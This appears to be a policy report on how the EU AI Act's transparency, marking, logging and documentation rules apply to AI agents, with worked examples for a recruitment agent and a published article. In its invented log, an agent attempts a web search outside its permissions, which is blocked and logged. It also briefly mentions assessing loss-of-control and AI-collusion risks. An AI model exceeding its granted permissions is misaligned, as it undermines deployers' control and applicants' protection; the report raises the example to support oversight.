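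Critics also argue that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two of the experts who led the drafting of the Marking Code reject this. One of them, Kalina Bontcheva, says that quality suffers only in very short texts. Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text, and says this will have no practical effect on quality. The company also says that its watermark adds no hidden characters and cannot be traced to a person, organisation or conversation. The watermark could therefore indicate that Claude probably helped to write a message, but not whose agent sent it.

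Fingerprinting and output logging leave the content unchanged. With fingerprinting, the provider computes a compact description of each picture or recording and stores it in a database. To check a file later, it computes the same kind of description and looks for a close match. With logging, the provider stores the text itself and searches it in a similar way. Both methods fail if someone alters the content too much to match, and both depend on a database that the provider must maintain and protect. Storing everything an agent has written for its users also creates a privacy risk.

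Forensic detection looks for traces that AI generation tends to leave in content, so it does not need marks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Marking Code, does not treat this method as mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

NIST's 2024 report *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) covers provenance data, watermarks, detection and ways to test them. It treats the techniques as complementary because each has limits, and providers can use it to choose and test a combination. The report sets no requirements, and it is about content, so it does not help providers decide which of an agent's actions produce something that needs a mark.

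### What signatories of the Marking Code commit to

The Marking Code has one section for providers and another for deployers, and a company may sign either or both. In the providers' section, the number of marks depends on the type of content:

| Content | Marks required under the Code |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and, from 200 tokens, a watermark |
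| Free-form text, such as a chat reply, of 200 tokens or more | A watermark |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | None |

A single mark is also enough for some physical products, such as a car's navigation system, if technical measures keep the output inside the product. Fingerprinting and logging are optional extras and are not enough on their own. Providers may use other techniques, or only one, if they can prove to the authorities that their approach performs at least as well.

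The 200-token threshold, which Uuk reports is roughly 150 words, matters for agents because many of their booking requests, customer replies and social media posts are shorter. The Guidelines do not exempt all such texts, since their exclusion for short outputs mentions only items like single words, captions and labels. A 100-word e-mail therefore falls within Article 50(2) but needs no mark under the Code. The words "technically feasible" can reconcile the two documents, because the Code's drafters concluded that watermarks in shorter texts lack even basic reliability. The recipient of such an e-mail must still rely on the notice under Article 50(1), where that applies.

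Agents often work with files made by other systems. Signatories commit to best efforts to preserve the metadata marks on such files, as far as open standards allow their systems to recognise the marks. An agent that resizes a marked picture for a presentation should therefore keep the mark. Signatories also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, although providers of open-source systems need only alert users to this practice. Signatories may not sell or promote tools for circumventing marks.

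More detailed information about a file's origin is optional. The European Commission encourages the Code's signatories to record the system's name, its provider and the time of generation. If a system performs several operations on the same content, the Code recommends recording them all in one metadata marker. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, takes the measure to refer to C2PA's format and a related one, CAWG. Neither the Code nor the Guidelines require a complete history of how an agent made a picture.

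The Code also requires signatories to offer a free tool that recognises each of their marks, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run. Signatories may restrict the detector for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because it can give misleading results. A landlord who receives a long e-mail from an agent may therefore be unable to check its watermark. The Code presents this restriction as temporary, but it is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, in which the Commission states that detection must be available to the people exposed to the content.

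Someone who finds a suspicious picture without metadata may now have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors interoperable. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, mark the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the detector to use, build a shared tool, or achieve a comparable result another way.

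Robustness is harder to assess. The Marking Code lists the alterations that marks should withstand, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing, translation cycles, and printing and scanning. It also requires signatories to test deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content, and to measure error rates. But it sets no maximum error rate, and recognised benchmarks did not exist when the Code appeared. Signatories therefore test against their own benchmarks, so two companies could both report a "robust" watermark after tests of very different difficulty.

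### Who signed, and what signing is worth

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 organisations as signatories on 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed as providers. Amazon and xAI were not on the list, but Article 50(2) still applies to their systems.

The Code does not mention agents. Its commitments apply to an agent's images, recordings and texts as they do to a chatbot's. A provider can therefore use the Code to learn how to mark a report, but only the Guidelines explain whether a browser action or a message to another agent needs a mark.

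Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission concluded in an opinion of 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers Article 50(2), (4) and (5). The AI Board, which represents the Member States, endorsed the opinion the next day. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance, although the Commission now describes the Code as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and authorities can still investigate a signatory.

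Signing the Code mainly makes supervision easier for companies. The European Commission expects authorities to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and following it may reduce a fine. Companies that have not signed should explain how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. They can also expect more requests for information.

### When a deployer must add a visible label

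Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that content is AI-generated or manipulated if it is a deep fake or a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool.

A deep fake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated. It must resemble something existing, such as a person, an object, a place, an organisation or an event, and people could wrongly take it for genuine or true. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented customer in an advertisement can therefore be a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a less intrusive disclosure.

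The rule on text is narrower. It covers only text open to a fairly large, indeterminate audience, which excludes private letters, internal memos and news summaries visible only to the person who requested them. The text must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that merits public debate, such as politics, health or the environment.

Deployers need not label such text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined the substance and checked the facts. Spell-checking and cursory approval do not count.

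An agent that publishes on its own fails the first condition because nobody has examined what the article says, even if the company running the agent accepts full legal responsibility for it. Having a second AI system check the first does not help, because the Commission expressly excludes automated review. The company could have an employee read and check each article before publication, but merely clicking "approve" would not be enough.

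The exception can also lapse after a proper review. If AI substantively changes the text after the editor has signed it off, the deployer must label it. For example, a company whose agent adds new figures to a published article every morning would have to review each substantive update or label the article.

The Marking Code is less clear about which text needs a label. It describes such text as having had no human review or editorial control and having nobody who holds editorial responsibility for it. Taken literally, this would exempt a company from labelling articles that nobody has read, as long as it accepts responsibility for them. The Act would still require a label, because its exception applies only if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, and a voluntary code cannot narrow a legal duty.

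Signatories of the deployers' section label content with the letters "AI", using a free icon from the Commission or an equivalent one. They place the label at the top of a text or near its headline, and they begin an audio deep fake with a short spoken disclaimer. Signatories that rely on human review must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe how the review works, but they need not record every article reviewed.

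### One agent, one article

Suppose an environmental association asks an agent to report on air pollution in its city. The agent searches the web, writes a program to analyse public measurements, draws a chart and generates a realistic picture of a smoggy street. It then publishes a 900-word article on the association's website and a social media post announcing it. Nobody at the association reads either text first. The association is the deployer, and the company that supplies the agent is the provider.

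| Output | Must the provider mark it? | Must the association label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, page visits and reasoning | No | No |
| Program, including its comments | No | No |
| Messages to a second agent that checks figures | No, if no person sees them | No |
| Chart drawn by the program | Probably not | No, if it shows the data accurately |
| Picture of the street | Yes | Yes, as a deep fake |
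| Article | Yes | Yes, because nobody reviewed it |
| Social media post | In principle, but the Code requires no mark under 200 tokens | Yes, if it informs the public about pollution |

The chart is the least certain case. Paragraph 64 of the Guidelines excludes content that results from simple data processing and is not specifically AI-generated, such as a rendered frame. This exclusion seems to cover a chart that ordinary plotting software draws from public measurements, even if an agent wrote the instructions. This reasoning fails if an image model draws the chart or the agent makes up the figures. The Commission does not mention charts, so a cautious provider would add signed metadata, which takes little effort and does not alter the picture.

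The number of marks the article needs depends on whether it is text in a container or free-form text, and the Marking Code does not separate the two clearly. Text in a container needs both metadata and a watermark, and the glossary's example is text in an HTML file. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and the example is text shown on a website. The sensible reading is that the category depends on what the agent produces. If the agent creates a complete HTML file, the file can carry metadata, but if it types into the website's editor, its output is only the words, so the watermark has to be in them.

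The association could avoid labelling the article by having a qualified employee check it before publication and by publishing the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. The provider would still have to mark the article, because the exception for human review applies only to Article 50(4). The picture would still need a label, because the exception covers only text.

The post needs a separate assessment. "Our new report is out" conveys too little to count as informing the public, but "Pollution near schools has risen by a fifth" states a fact on a matter of public interest. If the agent publishes the second version unreviewed, the association must label the post itself, because people who read only the post won't see a label on the linked article.

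## What must be documented and logged about an agent, and for whom?

A notice or a mark shows that an AI system is involved, but not how the agent works or why it acted as it did. The AI Act relies on records to explain this. They pass from the company that trains the model to the company that builds the agent, and then to the organisation that uses it. A small part of them also reaches the people the agent affects.

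Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on another firm's language model. It sells the agent to a logistics company, which uses it to screen applicants for a transport planner job. The table shows the main records in this chain. Its last column follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Record | Who supplies it | Who receives it | Amended in 2026? |
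|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model (Article 53, Annex XI) | Model provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Model provider | Software company | No |
| Technical documentation of the agent (Article 11) | Software company | Authorities and assessment bodies | Yes, with a simpler form for more small and mid-sized companies |
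| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Software company | Logistics company | No |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Software company builds the logging function | Whoever controls the logs keeps them | No |
| Notices about the agent's use (Article 26) | Logistics company | Workers and applicants | No |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Logistics company | Rejected applicant, on request | No |
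| Help along the supply chain (Article 25) | Earlier providers and suppliers | Provider of the high-risk system | Yes |

### What the model's provider must pass on

Article 53 requires two sets of documents about a general-purpose model. The fuller set, described in Annex XI, is for authorities. It must cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. It must also include what the model is designed to optimise for and the results of the provider's evaluations.

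Companies that build on the model receive the shorter set of documentation in Annex XII. For an agent builder, the most useful item is a description of how the model can interact with outside hardware or software. The provider must also explain the technical means of integrating the model, such as tools and infrastructure, and state the maximum size of its inputs. This maximum matters for an agent on a long task because it limits how much earlier material the model can take into account at once.

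The software company would learn from these items that the model can call a calendar or a database, and how to connect them. It might not learn how often the model calls the wrong tool, or whether its work gets worse after a hundred steps. Annex XII does not list evaluation results, and neither annex mentions autonomy.

The software company can still argue that it is entitled to more, because the annexes set only a minimum. Article 53 requires documentation that gives builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to comply with their own duties. A known tendency to misuse tools is a limitation. But the article also protects trade secrets and sets no test for a good understanding, so a builder may struggle to prove that a provider has withheld too much.

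The transparency chapter of the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the items in the two annexes and marks which of them go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to builders. The common layout makes models easier to compare, but the form has the same gaps on tool use and autonomy as the annexes it follows. It may remain the usual format for some time, since the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament timeline.

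Providers of open-source models don't have to supply either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. A company that builds an agent on a small open model may have to find out everything else by testing the model.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must test their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues explain how the Code's safety and security chapter applies these duties to agents. Signatories must test a model together with tools and supporting software, for example as part of an agent that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. They must always assess the risk of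 losing control of the model, and the sources of risk they consider include collusion with other AI systems.

An agent builder would most like to have this information. But Article 55 requires providers to report to authorities, who also receive the detailed descriptions of evaluations that Annex XI requires for these models. A builder receives such results only if the provider publishes them, agrees to share them or needs to include them to comply with Article 53.

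### When is an agent high-risk?

Whether the other records in the table are required depends mainly on whether the agent is high-risk, which depends on its intended purpose. The same software is high-risk if its provider offers it for screening job applicants, but not if the provider offers it for summarising meetings. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and statements. Advertising the agent in a brochure as a way to "find your best candidates" therefore counts towards its intended purpose, even if the manual describes a general office assistant.

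Nannini and colleagues place agents that screen CVs, rank candidates or hold first interviews by chat under point 4(a) of Annex III. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, but checking invoices and triggering payments do not by themselves make an agent high-risk. A customer service agent becomes high-risk if it is used in decisions on credit or insurance.

Most of these agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sound advice because a diagram of the software would not show that one of the agent's emails rejects a job applicant.

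Some agents used in recruitment may be exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. An agent that only puts interviews in a calendar could qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work, so an agent that ranks applicants normally could not qualify.

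A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the agent and register the agent in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law, removed the summary of the provider's reasons from this registration. The entry will still include the condition the provider relies on, but only the authorities can demand the full assessment.

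The 2026 amendments also narrowed the route by which an agent inside a regulated product becomes high-risk. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that orders supplies for a medical device would usually fall outside this route, but one that adjusts a patient's dose would not.

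### What the instructions for use must contain

From 2 December 2027, the software company must supply its recruitment agent with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Under Article 13, these must cover:

- the provider's identity and the agent's intended purpose;
- its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them;
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
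- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people;
- the measures for human oversight;
- changes that the provider has planned in advance;
- maintenance and software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Article 13 does not mention tools, permissions or other agents, but the instructions should still cover the risks they create. The provider must describe risks from foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. If the recruitment agent accepts reports from an outside agent that checks driving licences, the instructions should therefore explain what happens when a report is wrong. Listing the agent's tools and default permissions would be the simplest way to make such risks clear.

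Accuracy is more difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, which many agent tasks lack. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Ranking job applicants raises the same problem. A provider can measure whether the agent reads dates and qualifications correctly, but has no agreed correct order of 200 candidates to compare its ranking against.

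Even a sound figure may not hold in another workplace. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. With improved models and better oversight tools, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Instructions for using an agent should therefore state the tasks and conditions in which the provider tested it. This fits the duty to disclose circumstances that may affect accuracy.

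Providers of most Annex III systems must also file an electronic copy of these instructions in the EU database, which is largely open to the public. An applicant could then look up the recruitment agent's intended purpose and known weaknesses. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are exempt from this filing requirement. The technical documentation stays with the provider, but the provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the agent reaches the market.

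### What the agent must log, and for how long

Instructions describe how an agent should behave, while a log is an automatic record of what it did. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an online edition of the provision, the system must record events that are relevant for three purposes:

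- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a recruitment agent, the Act requires only a level of traceability appropriate to its purpose. A draft ISO/IEC standard on logging may add detail.

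Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep these logs with their financial records.

Control matters because many agents run on their provider's servers. If the logistics company can see only a dashboard, the software company holds the logs and must keep them. If the logistics company exports a copy, it must keep that copy too. Buyers should settle in the contract who holds the logs, or they may be unable to reconstruct a decision made in their own name.

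The six-month minimum may also be too short. A rejected applicant may complain later than that, when the log has been deleted and neither side can use it. Since the period must suit the agent's purpose, a careful provider would consider how long applicants have to bring a discrimination claim under national law. It would also store references to CVs instead of full copies, because a log kept for years can become a privacy risk.

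### An example of a log

In the following invented extract, the recruitment agent has to rank 212 applicants, and another company's agent checks their driving licences. Article 12 does not list any of these entries, so the last column applies the article's three purposes to each.

| Time | Entry | Required or good practice? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Run 4471 starts. Agent version 3.2. Task: rank 212 applications. Instructed by R. Vogel, recruiter | Version required; recruiter's name good practice |
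| 09:00:03 | Permissions: may read applications; may send e-mail after approval; may not search the web | Good practice |
| 09:01:10 | Tool call: open application 87. Succeeded | Good practice |
| 09:01:14 | Input from licence-checking agent: no valid licence found for applicant 87 | Required |
| 09:01:15 | Applicant 87 moves from 12th to 171st place | Required |
| 09:02:40 | Tool call: search the web for applicant 91. Blocked, no permission | Required |
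| 09:05:00 | Agent requests approval to send 150 rejections | Required |
| 09:05:09 | R. Vogel approves all 150 | Approval required; name good practice |
| 09:05:12 | Tool call: send 150 e-mails. Succeeded | Required |

The entries about applicant 87 are necessary because a mistaken licence check could exclude a qualified person. The final ranking alone does not give enough traceability, because it would not show that another company's agent had caused the drop. The blocked web search did no harm this time, but it also matters because both the provider and the deployer need to know that the agent tried to do something outside its permissions.

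Together, the two approval entries show that the recruiter took nine seconds to approve 150 rejections, so she cannot have considered them individually. Without both times, the log would show only that a human had approved the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design for human oversight and to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

Leaving out routine events, such as every successful opening of a file, is easier to defend. But they take few resources to record and may help an investigator discover that the agent never opened an application it rejected. The list of permissions is also good practice because it lets an investigator see what the agent could have done as well as what it did. The Act requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, but a name lets the company ask the right person what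 happened.

Two further measures, neither mentioned in Article 12, would improve this log. Protecting it against later changes would make it better evidence. Adding a reference number shared with the licence-checking company would let investigators match the entry at 09:01:14 to the other agent's records. Without that number, the logistics company knows what the other agent reported but may be unable to find out why.

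### What workers and applicants learn

The logistics company must tell people about the agent before it can expect them to ask about it. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Outside applicants are not yet workers, but Article 26(11) entitles them to a notice because the system helps make decisions about them. An employee who applies for the planner's job should benefit from both rules.

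People learn from these notices only that the company uses the system. Article 86 also gives them a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

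For applicant 87, a meaningful explanation would be that the agent moved her down the list because another company's system had found no valid licence, and that a recruiter then approved the rejection. She could reply by sending a copy of her licence. The logistics company can give this explanation only if it has the log or can get the relevant entries from the software company. Article 86 does not entitle her to see the log itself, although data protection law may give her access to the personal data in it.

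It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 12, 13, 19, 25 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a recruitment agent high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The right therefore probably has no practical effect before then, though an applicant could argue otherwise in court.

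Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain more than an individual can. Under the amended Article 77, they request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could request documents this way to investigate whether the agent systematically ranks women or older applicants lower.

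### When a general-purpose agent takes on a high-risk task

The software company in the example intended its agent for recruitment. But many agents are sold for general office work, and their providers cannot foresee every use. Suppose the logistics company instead buys a general office agent and has it rank the applicants.

If the agent's provider has not excluded such uses, the agent may have been high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. The provider would then have to supply the instructions and the logging function and meet the other requirements itself. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, the logistics company can become responsible instead. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. So does a company that puts its own name on a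 high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It is unclear whether a single instruction to rank some CVs changes the intended purpose, but a company that sets up the agent to screen every applicant would find it hard to argue that it has not changed that purpose.

This shift can leave a logistics company responsible for documenting software that it did not write. The amended Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to help by supplying:

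- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information on known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

However, if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, that exclusion releases it from the duty to help as well as from the high-risk rules. This is fair to a provider whose customer ignores the restriction, but it often leaves the company that most needs information about a general-purpose agent without a right to it. Such a company probably cannot meet the requirements alone, so it should choose an agent whose provider accepts recruitment as an intended use.

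Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with each component supplier on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, MLex reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and to penalise breaches. The final law does both, since Article 25(4) now expressly names AI models and a breach of Article 25(2) or 25(4) carries the same maximum fine as a breach of Article 50.

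For the recruitment agent, these agreements could supply what Annex XII leaves out, such as the model's error rates when it uses tools. They are harder to arrange for open-source components. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models, and someone who downloads such a model usually signs nothing with its developer. A similar problem arises when an agent finds a new online service during a task, because the agent's provider cannot have made an agreement with that service beforehand.

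### Why the information may still not reach the right company

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Model providers usually have the most technical expertise and resources, but they cannot foresee risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. System providers and deployers know the setting better but depend on the model provider for information about the model's limits. So no company can complete the risk assessment before the agent is in use, and each must revise its part as it gains experience.

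The case of applicant 87 shows how this might happen. The model's provider may know that the model tends to accept other agents' reports without checking them. The software company knows it has connected the model to a licence-checking agent. Only the logistics company knows that many of its applicants hold foreign licences, which the checking agent may be unable to find. None of these facts is alarming by itself, but together they mean the agent will probably reject qualified foreign drivers.

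More documentation from the model's provider would not reveal this risk, because the provider does not know about the licences. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately address responsibility that is spread over many companies. They also accept that some problems, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are best solved in the model, since otherwise every agent builder would have to create its own safeguard.

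The companies that supply the agent and its model also need information from the company that uses the agent. Article 26(5) requires the logistics company to monitor the agent, inform the software company of relevant findings and suspend use if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk. If it identifies a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law, it must immediately inform the software company and the authorities. But Articles 25, 26, 53 and 55 do not oblige the software company to pass such findings on to the model's provider, which may be the only company able to correct the model.

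The written agreements under Article 25(4) could close this gap if they required each party to report to the other. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services and components, and it would be useful for those terms to include a clause on reporting failures back to the supplier. Companies can already write such a clause into their own contracts with model providers.

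## Which standards give legal protection under the Act, and are they ready?

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail that the AI Act leaves open, such as which actions a high-risk agent must log. So far, the only one that gives a presumption of conformity under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, not what an agent's logs, instructions or notices contain. The standard on logging and transparency is still a draft, and the Commission has not requested one on the duty to disclose that an agent is AI.

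### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard for the AI Act goes through six steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular articles of the Act.
2. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The Commission checks whether the draft could qualify for citation.
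4. In a public enquiry, anyone interested can comment through a national standards body, and the experts then revise the draft.
5. The national standards bodies vote. If they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
6. The Commission assesses the final text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

The European Commission described most of this process in a reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The description of the early check in the third step comes from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with JTC 21's inclusiveness group.

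Until a published standard is cited, a company that follows it may be doing everything the Act requires, but it has to prove this itself. A mandatory annex, called Annex Z, links each standard's clauses to the Act's articles and shows which requirements the presumption of conformity can cover.

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For instance, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Reproducibility will be hard to achieve for agents, because the same agent may take different steps when it repeats a task. A standard could address this by specifying how many times to run a test and what share of the runs must succeed.

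Even a cited standard can lose its legal effect. If a Member State or the European Parliament objects that the standard does not fully satisfy the law's requirements, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Which duties have a standard or a code behind them

The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC, M/613, dates from 2025. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which all concern high-risk systems. Article 50 is not on that list. Article 9, on risk management, is also missing from the reply, but the request's recitals include it and JTC 21 is drafting a standard for it.

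This leaves the main transparency duties with very different support:

| Duty | Route to showing compliance | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, instructions and human oversight for high-risk systems (Articles 12 to 14) | Harmonised standard under Article 40, still a draft | Not yet |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | The Guidelines only | No |
| Marking of outputs (Article 50(2)) | Marking Code | No |
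| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | The Guidelines only | No |
| Labelling of deep fakes and certain texts (Article 50(4)) | Marking Code | No |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No, because no standard exists |

The Marking Code is based on Article 50(7), which provides for codes on detecting and labelling AI-generated content. That wording does not cover telling someone on the phone that the caller is an AI.

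A standard would not solve this problem under the present law. The European Parliament explains that the Act applies the presumption to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC could still write a useful standard on AI notices, but a provider that followed it would gain no presumption that its agent complies with Article 50(1).

Suppose the recruitment agent from the earlier example also interviews applicants by chat. Its provider may one day be able to rely on a cited standard for the log of each interview, but it will still have only the Guidelines and its own evidence to rely on for the notice at the start of the chat.

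The gap matters little for a simple chatbot, because one clear sentence is usually enough notice. It matters more for agents, because their providers have to decide how to recognise when an agent is likely to be in contact with a human and how hard the notice must be to suppress, and an agreed test would help with both decisions.

According to the European Parliament, general-purpose models could benefit from the presumption of conformity, but no standard covers them, so the Commission points to the code of practice as a comparable practical tool.

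If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and following these also creates a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It was considering interim guidance, which would help providers understand the law but would not create a presumption.

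### One standard finished, the others late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The updated request of June 2025 extended the deadline to August 2025, which the committee also missed.

Commission officials attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's newsletter. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with the level of detail, the structure and the way the standards fitted together. Later that year the experts on risk management were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of their text, and the cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after criticism from the Commission.

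EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026 and the formal vote on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by 30 July, when their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, records that it was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the month of publication, which matches the citation but is later than the publication of the standard itself.

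EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI systems must have under Article 17, meaning the procedures by which a company controls its own work. For the provider of a recruitment agent, these would include deciding who must approve a new version and how to check it before release. Following EN 18286 helps show that the company has suitable procedures, but an authority could still find that the agent's log leaves out important events.

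The legal effect of EN 18286 is also slightly uncertain. The recitals of M/613 describe the presumption in Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17 as well, since it requested and cited one. National authorities are unlikely to disagree, but a court could read Article 40 more narrowly.

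The other main standards were still in development in October 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

JTC 21 is also preparing a standard on conformity assessment, the Article 43 procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the requirements before selling it.

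Even with the delay, companies may not have the standards when they need them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law set fixed dates instead, so the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

The Commission cited EN 18286 almost nine months after the standard's public enquiry closed. At the same pace, the enquiry on prEN 18229-1 would have to close by early March 2027 for the Commission to cite that standard by the day the rules start. If the citation came only on that day, companies would have no time to adapt their agents to the final text before they needed its protection.

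CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the process. Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026. These probably include prEN 18229-1, because Nannini and colleagues list the same six outstanding drafts as the table above. Skipping the later formal vote saves months, but it gives national bodies one less chance to reject a weak text.

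### What is known about the logging and transparency draft

The most relevant standard here is prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging, transparency and human oversight*), which is intended to support Articles 12 to 14. In December 2025, ETUC expected the public enquiry to begin on 23 January 2026. In April, Nannini and colleagues still described the text as a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry in early 2026.

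They also report that the drafts, like the Act, have no separate requirements for agents. A standard for all high-risk systems would still apply to high-risk agents, but its requirements may not be specific enough. If it only required providers to record "relevant events", the provider of a recruitment agent would learn little more from it than from Article 12. A useful standard would specify whether the log must include blocked tool calls, messages from other agents and the time a person spent on an approval.

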